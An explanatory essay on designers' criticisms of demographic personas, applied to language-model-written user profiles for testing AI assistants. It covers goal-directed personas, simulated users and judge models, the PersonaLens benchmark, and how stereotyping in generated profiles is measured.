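# Designers' criticisms of demographic personas, applied to AI-generated user profiles for testing assistants

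## What is a goal-directed persona, and how are user profiles used to test AI assistants?

A persona is a description of an imagined user that designers write to guide decisions about a product. It is usually about a page long and includes the user's name, picture, job and goals. Personas spread among software designers after Alan Cooper, a programmer turned designer, described them in a 1999 book.

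People who test AI assistants now use a similar tool called a test profile, which is a description of an imagined user, often written by a language model. Testers use these profiles to find out how an assistant treats different people. Many such tests are part of deployment testing, which means testing an assistant under conditions meant to resemble its real use, before or after release. A persona and a test profile can look the same on the page. Designers have long complained that many personas are little more than a list of demographic attributes, which are facts such as age, gender, ethnicity or occupation that place a person in a population group. Whether this complaint also applies to test profiles depends on what personas and test profiles are each used for and how people make them.

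### The elastic user

In *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, first published in 1999, Cooper (2004) argued that programmers stretch the phrase "the user" to fit whatever they find convenient to build. A programmer who wants to leave people to hunt through the file system imagines a computer-literate expert, but imagines an obliging beginner when it is easier to take people through a fixed series of screens. Cooper called this figure the elastic user. A manager who wants to leave printing out of the first version has no reply to a programmer who points out that someone might want to print. If the team has agreed to design for a persona named Rosemary, the manager can settle the argument by pointing out that she has no interest in printing.

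Cooper also thought that a product for everybody would please nobody. For example, a car that gave a mother, a carpenter and a young executive a little of what each wanted would be a convertible van with room for lumber. He advised designers to pick one person and satisfy that person completely.

The first personas came from interviews. In *The Origin of Personas*, Cooper recalls that the users he met varied dramatically, but after a few conversations they fell into three groups with different goals, tasks and skills. He named them Chuck, Cynthia and Rob. Chuck was an analyst who used ready-made templates, Cynthia was an analyst who wrote templates and passed them on to Chuck, and Rob was the IT manager who supported them both. Kim Goodwin, director of design at Cooper's firm, told an interviewer in *Personas and Goal-Directed Design* that these early personas were not much more than a name,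 an occupation and a set of goals. The firm's designers added field research later.

A project for Sony Trans Com, which made in-flight entertainment systems, shows how the method works. In 1997 the company had a seat-back prototype that took passengers through six screens to look at a single film. Cooper's team interviewed Sony staff and airline crews, invented about thirty personas, and merged those with common goals until ten remained, four of them passengers. The team then designed the passenger screen for only one of them, Clevis McCloud, an old Texan with arthritis who didn't own a computer or want one. Clevis would not navigate menus, so the team gave him a single row of film posters and a large knob to scroll through it. This design was also acceptable to the other three passengers, a frequent flyer, a bilingual business traveller and a nine-year-old boy. The book gives Clevis's age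 as 65 in one place and calls him a septuagenarian in another, but the inconsistency doesn't affect the design, which depends on his stiff hands and his dislike of computers.

### Why goals define the persona

Cooper distinguished personas by their goals. A goal is an end condition, and a task is a step towards it. Travellers from St. Louis to San Francisco wanted speed, comfort and safety in both 1850 and 1999, but a traveller in 1850 packed a rifle for safety, whereas one in 1999 left it at home. Tasks change with technology, and Cooper blamed much frustrating software on developers who start from tasks.

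Designers tell goal-directed personas apart by their goals, which don't always follow demographic lines. Raul assembles lawnmowers and Cicely supervises the line. They share practical aims, but he wants stability and she wants a promotion, so they make two personas. Gerd is a senior Lufthansa captain on the Vancouver to Frankfurt route, and Francine is a new flight attendant who flies up and down California three times a day. They have little in common, but they need the same things from a wheeled cabin suitcase, so either could be the persona for it.

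*The Inmates* sorts goals into personal, practical, corporate and false ones, and puts the personal ones first, above all the wish not to feel stupid. The later textbook by Cooper, Reimann and colleagues (2014), *About Face*, works with three kinds of user goal:

- An experience goal is how the person wants to feel while using the product, for instance organised or in control.
- An end goal is what the person wants to have achieved by the time they finish, such as getting the best deal. Designers most need to get these right.
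- A life goal is a long-term ambition, which may have little to do with the product.

### From interviews to a persona

Designers build a goal-directed persona from research on real users and define it by what the person wants to achieve and how they behave. *Modeling Users*, a set of university lecture slides by Mahyar, sets out the textbook's seven-step procedure. Designers group the people they have interviewed by role, list the behavioural variables on which those people differ, and place each interviewee on each variable. They then look for significant patterns, work out the characteristics and goals that go with each, check the set for gaps and duplicates, and finally write each persona's story. The variables cover what people do, how they think about the subject, their education and ability to learn, why they are involved, and their skills.

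In an article for MarketingProfs, Goodwin wrote that a dozen hour-long interviews are usually enough for a simple consumer product, while a complex business application may take several dozen. The interviewer can stop when the next person's answers become predictable. A project typically yields about twenty variables for each role, most of them ranges with two ends. For online shopping, one might run from caring only about price to caring only about service. The designer needs to place interviewees correctly relative to one another, but it doesn't matter whether someone is 45 or 50 per cent of the way along. When the same people are close together on six or eight variables, the designer has probably found a pattern and can give it a working name such as "the bargain-hunter". Consumer products usually produce two or three such patterns.

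The traits in a cluster also need a plausible connection. It makes sense that price-conscious shoppers spend a long time comparing prices. If the price-conscious interviewees all own cats, that may be a coincidence, and such coincidences are common with only a dozen interviews. Goodwin was equally strict about the narrative, calling a description that its writers cannot trace back to data "a creative writing project". She advised teams without research to settle for a "provisional persona", which lists a few goals and one or two other characteristics, without a narrative.

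### What demographics were for

Demographic attributes play a small part in this procedure. Goodwin includes them as variables where they seem to affect behaviour, but warns against focusing on them because behavioural variables will influence the design far more. Cooper wrote that marketing departments base their personas on demographics and distribution channels to understand sales, whereas a design persona concerns only the person who will use the product.

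Yet Cooper's own personas are full of personal details. Emilee drives a dark-blue 1991 Toyota Camry with a child's seat in the back and a scrape on the bumper. The scrape is meant to make Emilee real to programmers, who would otherwise go back to thinking about a generic "user". Cooper held that a persona should be precise even if that made it somewhat less accurate, and he applied this to demographics too. He was willing to vary race, gender and nationality, other things being equal, but he wanted "believability, not diversity", so he would make a nurse a woman, because most nurses are women, and a computer technician a pimply 23-year-old man.

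Goodwin disagreed. She argued that readers take detail as a sign that somebody observed it, so a detailed persona without research behind it misleads them. The two positions are hard to reconcile, even though they came from the same firm. A stereotype makes a persona easier to believe whether or not it is true of the product's users, and colleagues who believe in the persona have no reason to check its accuracy.

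### Personas at Microsoft

Pruitt and Grudin had used personas at Microsoft for three years when they wrote *Personas* (2003), the fullest early account of the method inside a large company. Earlier attempts at the company had gone wrong in four ways. Teams did not believe in the characters, because a committee had obviously invented them or because their link to data was unclear. The characters were often presented only as a résumé enlarged to poster size. Nobody knew how to use them, and managers gave the effort little support.

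Pruitt and Grudin's remedy was a "foundation document" for each persona, with footnotes and links from its characteristics to the supporting research. The document for Patrick Blakeman, a small-business owner persona, has fourteen headings, one of which is "Demographic Attributes". Others cover a day in his life, his goals and fears, his computer skills and his attitudes to technology. In the largest effort, 22 people spent about two months creating six personas. The team started with market segmentation studies, cut findings out of research reports, pinned them to a wall in related groups and wrote the personas' stories from those groups. They then visited real users who broadly matched a persona to check whether the details matched too. Pruitt and Grudin wanted every statement in a persona to come from data but conceded that they had not quite achieved this.

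The team then used the personas to evaluate features. In one spreadsheet, they scored each proposed feature for each persona, from −1 (confuses or annoys them) to +2 (they love it), and weighted the scores by market share. With weights of 50, 35 and 15, a feature that the first persona loves and the other two find useful scores 2 × 50 + 35 + 15 = 150. A feature that annoys the first persona, is useful to the second and leaves the third indifferent scores −50 + 35 + 0 = −15, and the team should probably drop it.

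Pruitt and Grudin saw more use in demographics than Cooper did. Each persona has a gender, an age, a race and a family, so a team can easily see what kinds of users it has been assuming. A set made up entirely of middle-aged white men would be an obvious mistake. This argument concerns the whole set of personas, so it holds even if no single demographic fact changes a design decision.

Microsoft's testers also used the personas. A quality-assurance engineer might work through a product as Sondra one day and as Ichiro the next, and one experienced tester felt this led him to "the right kind" of problems. Pruitt and Grudin had not formally measured the personas' effect, so the evidence for it comes from the impressions of people who ran or used the programme.

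### How a profile-based test works

The Microsoft tester had to imagine for himself what Sondra would do. In a profile-based test of an AI assistant, software can do most of that work. First someone, often with a language model's help, writes the profile. The tester then needs a way to put the imagined person in front of the assistant. One option is a fixed message. The other is a simulated user, a language model with instructions to play the person in the profile and talk to the assistant. The assistant answers, once or over many turns, and a person or a judge model scores what it produced. (A judge model is a language model that scores the assistant's answers.)

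A fixed message keeps the wording identical across runs, which makes comparisons cleaner, but it can't answer if the assistant asks a question. A simulated user can reply, though it may not reply as a real person would.

Suppose a company is about to release an assistant that helps households with their budgets. A tester who wants to see how it serves a low-paid worker could write a thin profile:

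> Maria, 34, Hispanic, cleaner, Texas.

A goal-directed profile of the same person might read:

> Maria is a 34-year-old Hispanic cleaner in Texas. She cleans offices four evenings a week and private houses when she can get the work, so her income varies from $1,900 to $2,700 a month. Her rent of $950 is due on the 1st, but her main pay arrives on the 5th. She owes $3,400 on a credit card at 27 per cent interest and has about $250 in the bank. She wants to get through each month without a late fee, clear the card within a year and a half, and get help with money without feeling told off. One day she would like to run her own cleaning business. She writes short messages on her phone between jobs. She lists her bills readily but mentions the card only if someone asks about debts. If the assistant asks for more than two or three figures at once, she puts the phone away. When a total looks wrong,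 she checks it against her banking app and says so.

The second paragraph gives Maria's end goals, then an experience goal, then a life goal. Her pay dates and card debt are circumstances, facts about a person's situation that change which answer is good for them. Her silence about the card and her impatience with long questions are behavioural attributes, facts about how a person acts in a conversation. Neither version is based on interviews, so by Goodwin's rule the longer one remains creative writing until research on people in Maria's position supports it.

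### Three places where a profile can enter

A tester can give Maria's profile to the simulated user, to the assistant or to the judge, and the choice changes what the test measures.

If only the simulated user has the profile, the assistant has to infer who the user is from cues in the conversation, such as a statement, a name or a style of writing. The test then shows what the assistant notices or asks about. With the thin profile, if the assistant asks about her debts, a simulated Maria has to make up an answer, and may make up a different one on the next run.

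The tester can also put the profile in the assistant's context (the text it receives along with the user's message) or in its memory of earlier conversations. The assistant then has the information about the card from the start, and the tester can see how it uses that information.

The judge also needs the profile, to assess whether the assistant's advice suits the user. Say Maria asks how much she should save each month and the assistant suggests putting $200 into a savings account. A judge who knows only that she is a 34-year-old cleaner in Texas has no grounds to object, but one with the longer profile can see that she is paying more than $75 a month in interest on the card and that the assistant never asked about debts.

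Some tests combine these roles. The evaluation in *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) uses 32 judge models, each with its own profile: 8 experts, 17 intermediate users and 7 novices, aged 22 to 68, from nine world regions. Each judge holds a conversation with the assistant and then scores it, and the profile governs both how the judge talks and how strictly it scores. The reasoning is that experts ask follow-up questions that expose shallow answers a novice would accept. But when an expert gives a lower score, it is hard to tell whether the assistant did worse in that conversation or the judge was stricter.

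### PersonaLens, a worked case

*PersonaLens* (Zhao, Vania and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the University of Edinburgh, Amazon and University College London, uses all three places. It is designed to measure personalisation, or how well an assistant adapts to a user's preferences while getting a task done. Each of its 1,500 profiles has three parts. The demographic attributes came from 1,500 real people who had taken part in an earlier study, PRISM. A language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, used those attributes to invent the person's preferences in up to twenty domains, from alarms to travel, and summaries of past conversations with an assistant. One profile describes a Canadian man aged 35 to 44 who works full-time, likes science fiction and Christopher Nolan, and prefers a reclining seat in the middle rows.

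Zhao and colleagues added 111 tasks to the profiles. Of these, 86 stay within one domain and 25 span several, such as planning a weekend with a film, a dinner and a match to watch. Each pairing of user and task also has a situation, which specifies the location, device, time of day, day of the week, and whether the surroundings are quiet or noisy. That makes 122,133 combinations. To limit costs, they used 50 of the profiles and 4,096 conversations in their experiments.

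The simulated user receives the profile, task and situation, and opens each conversation with a short request without stating specific preferences. The conversation ends when the simulated user is satisfied or after 20 turns, or 30 for tasks that span domains. A judge model with the same profile then decides whether the assistant completed the task and rates its personalisation from 1 to 4. On a sample of 100 conversations, the judge agreed well with three human annotators on task completion (a Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but less well on personalisation, which the benchmark was built to measure (0.52).

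Zhao and colleagues also varied what the assistant received. The assistant was again Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, so the absolute levels are out of date, but the differences between rows are still of interest.

| What the assistant received | Personalisation, one domain | Personalisation, several domains |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to personalise | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| Instructions and demographic attributes | 2.16 | 2.05 |
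| Instructions and situation | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Instructions and past conversations | 2.59 | 2.32 |
| All of these | 2.57 | 2.31 |

Demographic attributes barely improved the assistant's scores, even though the same model had invented the preferences from those attributes. Summaries of past conversations improved the scores a good deal, but partly because of the marking scheme. A score of 3 requires the assistant to apply preferences from past conversations unprompted, which it can hardly do without information from those conversations. The scheme gives no credit for using demographic attributes as such, so their small effect here is weak evidence about their value in other tests.

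A PersonaLens profile is much more detailed than "Maria, 34, Hispanic, cleaner, Texas", but most of what it adds is preferences, and the goals come from the tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked for tasks general enough for different users to share, so everyone given the film task has the same goal, a recommendation that fits their preferences. Cooper would have started with the goal and used it to define the person. The benchmark has a finance domain with seven tasks. Its preference fields record which sectors a user favours, where they get their financial news and which financial company they prefer, but there is no field for Maria's credit card.

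## What have designers said is wrong with demographic personas?

Designers have five main complaints about demographic personas, and they often make several of them at once. In 2006 Stewart Dean wrote to a mailing list for information architects, the people who organise the content of websites, about profiles of the type "This is jack, he's 22 and he drives a Ford." He objected that there was no real Jack, that such profiles were full of assumptions and prejudice, and that they were useless to anyone building a website. Saffer (2006), in *Rant about bad IA practice*, replied that most people make personas badly, from marketing data or their own imaginations, and that a good one comes from research and describes common behaviour. This deals with the objection about usefulness, but readers can still bring their prejudices to a well-researched persona. The complaints need separate answers:

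1. Demographic facts trigger stereotypes in the reader.
2. Demographic attributes do not explain what people do.
3. Personas lose the behavioural detail that designers need.
4. Nobody can check a persona against real users.
5. Each added attribute shrinks the number of people whom the persona describes.

*Are Personas Done?* (Salminen, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 papers and listed twelve criticisms, including the further complaints that personas can take months to make, cost tens of thousands of dollars and then go unused. These apply to personas of any kind, as do complaints 4 and 5, which are as much of a problem for a goal-directed persona as for a list of demographic facts.

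### Complaint 1: demographic facts trigger stereotypes

In Inclusive Software's *Describing Personas*, the design researcher Indi Young argued that readers interpret phrases such as "low-income" and "single mother" through their own lives, the people they know and what they have read. A designer who learns only that Maria is a 34-year-old Hispanic cleaner will still form a picture of her, based mostly on the designer's own experience and reading.

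Turner and Turner (2010), in *Is stereotyping inevitable when designing with personas?*, explain why stereotyping happens so easily. A stereotype is an exaggerated belief about a category of people, and it saves mental effort. Someone looking for a school's caretaker will try the older man before the young woman, and will often be right. But stereotypes also change how people interpret what they see. In experiments Turner and Turner cite, some people saw a nudge as a jovial shove when a white person gave it and as a violent push when a black person did.

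The people who write personas stereotype too. Turner and Turner asked 42 male design students to design an iPhone app for women, and nearly all of them described a successful, busy, sociable and attractive woman in her mid-twenties. Professionals also stereotype. At Deutsche Telekom, an all-female research team assembled kits of materials and questions to gather ideas for mobile phones. They supplied rubber, leather, fabric and fur but no steel, and asked about handbags and the need for security.

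In *Gender-Inclusiveness Personas vs. Stereotyping*, Hill, Haag and colleagues (2017) tested whether a persona can avoid the problem. They used Abby, a persona from GenderMag, a method for finding software features that suit one gender's habits better than another's. Abby's page describes her job, her background and five problem-solving traits, such as her confidence with computers and her attitude to risk. All 86 participants read essentially the same text, but 42 saw it with a photo of a young white woman and 44 saw it with four photos of different people, including men. The participants then rated Abby on 17 traits on a seven-point scale. The extra photos made no significant difference, so Hill and colleagues pooled the ratings and compared them with scores for real men and women from earlier research.

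| Trait | Abby | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditionally masculine traits | 3.6 | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Traditionally feminine traits | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Warmth | 4.9 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Competence | 4.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

Hill and colleagues seem to overstate their conclusion that readers saw Abby as neither typically feminine nor typically masculine, and that she had not triggered harmful stereotypes. Participants rated her as more feminine than masculine and more warm than competent, and 62 per cent of the friends they named as being like her were women. All the participants read about someone called Abby. Having half of them read the same text about a man would have shown how much her gender mattered. The photos were also a weak treatment, since eye-tracking showed that 14 participants spent about two seconds of more than two minutes looking at them.

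Removing the demographic facts may not prevent stereotyping either, because descriptions of behaviour may also trigger it. Hill and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of the whole set of GenderMag personas by two of their co-authors, Nicola Marsden and Maren Haag. Readers judged the personas with problem-solving traits more common among men to be more competent, although all the personas were meant to be equally competent.

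One reply to this complaint is that stereotypes can be accurate. A year after their first exercise, Turner and Turner gave 51 students a similar task without specifying female users, and 78.4 per cent of the resulting iPhone users were male, close to the true figure of 75 per cent for Britain in 2009. But the students may have been describing people like themselves, at a time when iPhone owners were mostly young men. The match also concerns only the proportion of men in the whole set, so it is no evidence that any individual persona was accurate.

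In *Personas and Identity*, Marsden and Pröbster (2019) argue that designers should not accept stereotypes as unavoidable or useful. They say a simplified persona can feel authentic because it matches the image designers already have, which gives them a false sense of understanding. They recommend showing that a person belongs to several groups at once, since being a homemaker, a Muslim and a man is different from being any one of these alone.

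Other designers have suggested writing personas in pairs, studying unusual users, or teaching teams about the psychology of stereotyping. Turner and Turner found the evidence for these measures "patchy at best". They do mention one finding relevant to short profiles, which is that bullet-point personas seemed more prone to stereotyping than narrative ones when designers knew little about the group of users.

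### Complaint 2: demographics do not explain what people do

Young (2026) wrote in *Know What People Are Thinking?* that "Demographics don't cause cognition". One example is a finding that parents in a certain zip code are more willing to invest in their children's future. A company that acts on this still doesn't know why those parents are willing, or whether its product has anything to do with the reason. Young would keep a well-researched persona but replace the demographic descriptions with the person's reasoning, which rarely follows demographic lines. Maria's profile would omit her age and ethnicity but keep her wish to get help with money without feeling told off.

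Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School popularized a similar argument, which marketers call "jobs to be done". A buyer's age or income may correlate with a purchase, but the buyer makes it to get something done, and another buyer of the same age and income may not need to do that.

A correlation can still be useful to a designer who doesn't know its cause. Hill and colleagues summarise research in which women were, on average, less confident than men with computers, more averse to risk when using software, and less inclined to experiment with unfamiliar features. The GenderMag researchers used these differences to choose the traits in their personas, and designers could then work from the traits themselves. The researchers also created two personas called Pat, a woman and a man with identical traits, to make the point that software should suit a trait whoever has it. Young also accepts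 using demographics to track a whole population, as long as nobody bases decisions on them without finding out why the differences exist.

Finding a better alternative is harder. Turner and Turner recall a 1996 proposal that designers use personality research to describe users, including a model with up to 120 constructs. Almost fifteen years later, they knew of no successful application. Demographic personas probably survive partly because a team can learn someone's age with one question but needs interviews to learn how that person reasons.

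### Complaint 3: behavioural detail is lost

For *How Do Designers and User Experience Professionals Actually Perceive and Use Personas?* (2012), Matthews, Judge and Whittaker interviewed 14 experienced practitioners, ten of them designers, at one large technology company. Most found personas useful for explaining users to managers and programmers, but only three made full use of them in their own design work. Six used only the persona's name, photo and job details, such as responsibilities, skills and software. The other five did not design with personas.

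The practitioners had four objections to personas. They found them abstract, because they couldn't see how the character had been drawn from the research data, and impersonal, because the details didn't make the character someone they understood. They also thought that some personal details misled designers by limiting a design for no good reason, and that others distracted them. One designer was happy to leave out the fact that "Paul" liked bicycle rides, as long as the team still knew that he used Microsoft Word to import his test plans.

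A user-experience specialist in the study explained that unusual personal facts come to dominate a persona because they are easier to think up and communicate than someone's skills, responsibilities and goals, which are more useful. These facts become more prominent as the team develops the persona, until it has a nice picture, a fancy job title and an exciting life but no longer includes the important things.

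This is only partly a complaint about demographics. Bicycle rides are not a demographic attribute, and most of these practitioners wanted facts about the person's job, even though occupation is a demographic attribute. They were designing business software, so a person's job was a good guide to how that person would use it. A job would be a much poorer guide to how someone uses a household budgeting assistant.

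David Travis, a usability consultant, partly blames marketing departments for development teams' low opinion of personas. He says in Userfocus' *Are personas past their prime?* that marketers began making personas to represent market segments, and development teams were then discouraged from making their own, although one segment can contain several kinds of user. The teams could not make design decisions with the marketers' personas and decided that personas in general weren't much use.

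Travis doesn't recommend going back to raw data, because a team that skips the analysis may end up following whichever user complains the loudest. Once the team has done its research, he suggests sketching a rough persona on a sheet of flip-chart paper divided into quarters. One quarter holds a name and a drawing, another holds facts such as age, gender and job title, a third holds behaviours, and the last holds needs and goals.

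The three enthusiasts whom Matthews and colleagues interviewed replied instead that personal details help when designers know the users well. One said that a colleague had decided two personas, Bob and Jennifer, were having a secret affair, and that the team had designed a privacy feature around it. All three had created personas, and two had taken a training course in the method, so it is hard to tell whether their success came from the personas, the training or the time they had spent with real users.

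There is some evidence that teams use a persona more when it is built around behaviour. When participants in Hill and colleagues' study evaluated a word processor from Abby's point of view, they mentioned her in 34 per cent of their conversational turns, compared with 10 per cent in an earlier study of other personas. The GenderMag procedure may account for part of the difference, because evaluators following it are meant to consider the persona's traits at each step.

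### Complaint 4: personas cannot be checked against real users

Chapman and Milham wrote *The Personas' New Clothes* (2006) from inside Microsoft, where Chapman had counted more than 200 personas in use. They questioned whether any evidence could show that a persona was wrong. Suppose a survey found that few small-business owners shared the attitudes of Patrick, Pruitt and Grudin's small-business owner persona. Patrick's creators could reply that he was fictional and that the survey didn't matter.

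Pruitt and Grudin had checked their personas by visiting real users, but Chapman and Milham objected that people reporting such checks never stated precisely what would count as success. Chapman and Milham knew of no case in which data had refuted a persona. Outsiders could not repeat the checks either, because companies generally kept the personas and the research behind them confidential.

When evidence can't settle a disagreement about users, the most powerful person may decide. Chapman and Milham imagine a senior manager whose sister owns a small business and has different needs from the persona Patrick. The manager can trust the sister over the persona. They also mention a real manager who tore down posters of a persona he wanted his team to ignore. A persona can also change over time. Salminen and colleagues describe one who began as a middle-aged businessman and became a younger careerist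 of either sex, who might be a plumber, a nurse or a vet.

Salminen and colleagues think technology can help. Software can build personas from large amounts of online data, such as records of what people view, and rebuild them when behaviour changes. This makes the link to real users easier to inspect, but it doesn't resolve complaint 1. Marsden and Pröbster warn against assuming that a persona is immune to stereotyping because it comes from data, and argue that better quantitative data alone will not produce better personas.

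The complaint is also too sweeping. A survey can't refute a fictional character, but it can show how many small-business owners share Patrick's attributes, an approach Chapman used two years later. Chapman and Milham also proposed experiments on the method as a whole, such as giving several teams the same customer data to see whether they would produce similar personas. Their criticism covers only personas presented as factual descriptions of users, and they expressly exclude those used only to inspire a design.

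### Complaint 5: each added attribute shrinks the number of people described

A team can have good evidence for every fact in a persona and still not know whether anyone fits all of them. Suppose a budgeting assistant has a million users. Half are women, 30 per cent are in their thirties, 20 per cent are Hispanic, 25 per cent live in Texas and 10 per cent work as cleaners. If these attributes are independent, meaning that having one doesn't change the chance of having another, the share of users with all five is the product of the five shares.

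| Attribute added | Share with this attribute | Share with all so far | Users out of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 50% | 50% | 500,000 |
| In her thirties | 30% | 15% | 150,000 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 3% | 30,000 |
| Lives in Texas | 25% | 0.75% | 7,500 |
| Works as a cleaner | 10% | 0.075% | 750 |

None of the five attributes is rare, but together they describe only 750 people in a million.

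Real attributes are seldom independent, and correlation can change the result a great deal. For two attributes with shares p and q and a correlation of r, the share of people who have both is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With no correlation, 5 per cent of the users would be both women and cleaners (0.5 × 0.1). With a correlation of 0.3, 9.5 per cent would be both (0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15), nearly twice as many. With a negative correlation, the share would be below 5 per cent.

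A team using a profile with five attributes needs to know how many users have all five. If 30 per cent of the 7,500 Hispanic women in their thirties in Texas are cleaners, instead of 10 per cent, the profile describes 2,250 people, and if none are, it describes nobody. The most it could describe is 100,000 people, the 10 per cent of users with the rarest attribute, and only if every cleaner among the users also had the other four attributes. The five percentages alone are therefore compatible with any number from zero to 100,000.

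Chapman and Milham applied the same reasoning to Patrick. They counted at least 21 attributes in his description and assumed, for illustration, that each was independent and true of half the population. The description would then fit about 0.000048 per cent of the population (one half to the power of 21), or roughly 134 people in the United States. They stressed that these assumptions were arbitrary. Without data on how often the attributes occur together, nobody could know whether Patrick represented a million people or none.

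Chapman, Love and colleagues (2008), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Personas as Information*, then tested the idea on real data. They treated a persona as a list of survey answers. "33 years old", for example, became "31–40 years old", because an exact age would match too few people. They used six market-research surveys, five of computer users and one of IT administrators, with between 268 and 10,307 respondents each. For each survey, a program generated 10,000 descriptions by randomly picking two to eleven questions and one answer to each. It picked common answers more often than rare ones, so that the descriptions would not be needlessly obscure, and then counted the respondents who matched every answer in each description.

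The number of people matched fell quickly as descriptions included more attributes. Chapman and colleagues looked at descriptions at the 99th percentile, which matched more people than 99 per cent of others with the same number of attributes. With nine or more attributes, even these matched nobody in five of the six surveys. The exception was the survey of IT administrators, who presumably resemble one another more than computer users in general do.

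This finding has two limitations. First, a description that matches nobody in a sample may still fit some people in the population. By a standard rule of thumb, if none of 10,307 respondents match, the true share could be as high as about 0.03 per cent, or 300 people in a million, and in the survey with 268 respondents it could be over 1 per cent. Second, the program chose attributes at random, whereas a designer who follows Cooper's method looks for attributes that occur together. Chapman and colleagues accept that a carefully made persona might do better, but it would have to beat the top 1 per cent of random descriptions, and they think its authors should show that it does.

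Cooper could answer that the number of matching people does not matter. Presumably few airline passengers resembled Clevis McCloud, but the screen designed for him also suited the other passenger personas. Chapman and colleagues did not test whether personas lead to better products, and they accept that a persona might be useful for inspiration even if it describes nobody. Their result matters for claims that a persona represents a group of users.

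It also makes complaint 3 harder to address. Adding goals and behaviour to a demographic persona makes it more useful for design, but each new attribute that the others don't already imply reduces the number of people who fit. A team can limit this loss by dropping demographic facts that don't inform the design, using ranges instead of exact values, or choosing attributes that research has found to occur together.

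Making several personas helps only up to a point. Marsden and Pröbster note that designers usually make fewer than ten, so a team that tries to match the make-up of its users will leave out minorities. If 5 per cent of users are blind, a proportional set of six personas won't include a blind person.

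## Are AI-generated user profiles mostly demographic, and are they stereotyped?

Designers usually make fewer than ten personas for a product, but a language model can write thousands of user profiles. A fault in how it writes them can therefore affect a whole test. Designers complain, among other things, that the text of a persona consists mostly of demographic attributes and that it repeats stereotypes. A profile can have either fault without the other. "Maria, 34, Hispanic, cleaner, Texas" is almost entirely demographic but contains no stereotype until a reader or a model adds details, while a long profile full of goals and habits can be stereotyped throughout.

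Researchers who use language models to write personas ask mainly for demographic facts. Stereotyping is harder to measure, and the clearest evidence of it comes from prompts that name a minority group and let the model describe the person.

### What researchers ask language models to write

Salminen, Amin and Jansen (2025), in *Using AI for User Representation*, collected 83 prompts from 27 research articles on AI-written personas and listed every attribute the researchers had requested, for a total of 150 requests.

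| Kind of attribute | Requests | Share | Most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 78 | 52% | age (16), name (12), occupation (11), gender (11) |
| Attitudes | 19 | 12.7% | personality (4), goals (2), needs (2), attitudes (2) |
| Summary | 18 | 12% | background (8), description (4) |
| Behaviours | 18 | 12% | interests (5), behaviour (4), hobbies (3) |
| Context | 17 | 11.3% | challenges (5), requirements (2), experiences (2) |

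Researchers asked for age 16 times and for goals twice. A model given only the four most common requests would produce a profile very similar to the short profile of Maria.

The exact share depends on the definitions. Salminen and colleagues count names as demographic. Without the 12 names, 66 of the remaining 138 requests are demographic, or 48 per cent. A request for someone's "background" could also include circumstances such as debt or illness. But interests and hobbies make up almost half of the behaviour category, and they are weak evidence of how a person would use an assistant. Only tone of voice and style, which researchers requested once each, clearly concern how someone acts in a conversation.

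The profiles were also short. Researchers asked for 5.48 attributes on average, whereas an earlier review found an average of 8.83 in data-driven personas, which software builds from large amounts of user data. The real difference may be smaller, because the review counted attributes in finished personas, and a model can add details that nobody requested. But 11 of the 27 sets of prompts limited the length of the text, in one case to 30 words.

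None of this shows that language models tend to produce demographic profiles on their own, since people wrote the prompts. Salminen and colleagues note that earlier reviews found demographic attributes were central to personas long before language models wrote any. Some of the researchers were also studying bias, which gave them a reason to ask for characteristics such as gender.

### What profiles in experiments contain

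The 83 prompts come from persona research, so they are only indirect evidence about the profiles people use to test assistants. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas in experiments on language models. These studies are closer to assistant testing, but in many of them the model plays the persona itself, so not all of them test how an assistant treats a user.

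About half of the studies (30) named no sociodemographic attributes in their main text. Twenty-five studies mentioned gender, 19 age, 17 race or ethnicity, and 16 political views. Only five mentioned economic status and only five mentioned disability, although both can change which answer is good for a person.

A study can leave out demographics and still not describe users' goals or circumstances. One persona in the review includes the statement "I love to go to Disney World." A third of the studies reused collections of personas without changing them, so patterns in one collection can carry over into many experiments.

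Batzner and colleagues found it harder to tell whom the personas were meant to represent. In 27 studies the target was an unspecified general population, and only 22 (35 per cent) discussed whether the personas were representative. Some researchers shared only a few example personas. Because of such gaps, Batzner and colleagues reviewed the papers instead of comparing the personas, so their counts cover what researchers reported and may miss attributes that appear only in the full sets.

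Two tests offer alternatives to demographic profiles. *PersonaArena* (2026), a framework for testing how well models play a role, draws its 1,000 personas from blog posts because its developers considered basic demographic information insufficient. *Back in Style* (2026) defines eight simulated customers entirely by how they write. A sociolinguist set target levels for eight features, including message length, hedging, politeness, capital letters and acronyms such as "lol". The simulated customer may still receive a name with the task, and an assistant could guess gender or ethnicity from it.

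Lists of separate attributes are useful to testers in one way, because software can vary them in a controlled way. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) had models with different personas argue, one as a convincer and the other as a skeptic. Roy built the personas attribute by attribute and compared pairs that were 0, 50 or 90 per cent similar. It would be much harder to tell whether two life stories are 50 per cent similar.

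### How researchers measure stereotyping

Most recent studies of stereotyping in generated profiles use measures derived from two 2023 papers. In the first, *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write 2,700 descriptions of imagined people. They then looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in descriptions of one group than in those of a reference group. They used white people and men as the reference groups because people writing in English tend to treat both as the default and to mention race or gender mainly when describing others.

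To find marked words, researchers compare how common each word is in two sets of texts. One version of the score is

z = [log((c₁ + p) / (N₁ − c₁ + P − p)) − log((c₂ + p) / (N₂ − c₂ + P − p))] / √(1/(c₁ + p) + 1/(c₂ + p)).

Here c₁ is the number of times the word appears in texts about the group, and N₁ is the number of words in those texts. c₂ and N₂ are the same counts for the reference group. p is the word's count in the whole collection, and P is the collection's total word count. Adding p and P to both sides stops rare words from getting extreme scores. A word is marked if z is above 1.96.

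Suppose a model writes 10,000 words about Hispanic people and 10,000 about white people. "Vibrant" appears 40 times in the first set and 5 times in the second, so p is 45 and P is 20,000. Its score is 2.98, so "vibrant" is a marked word. If "family" appears 120 times in the first set and 100 times in the second, its score is only 0.79, so it isn't marked.

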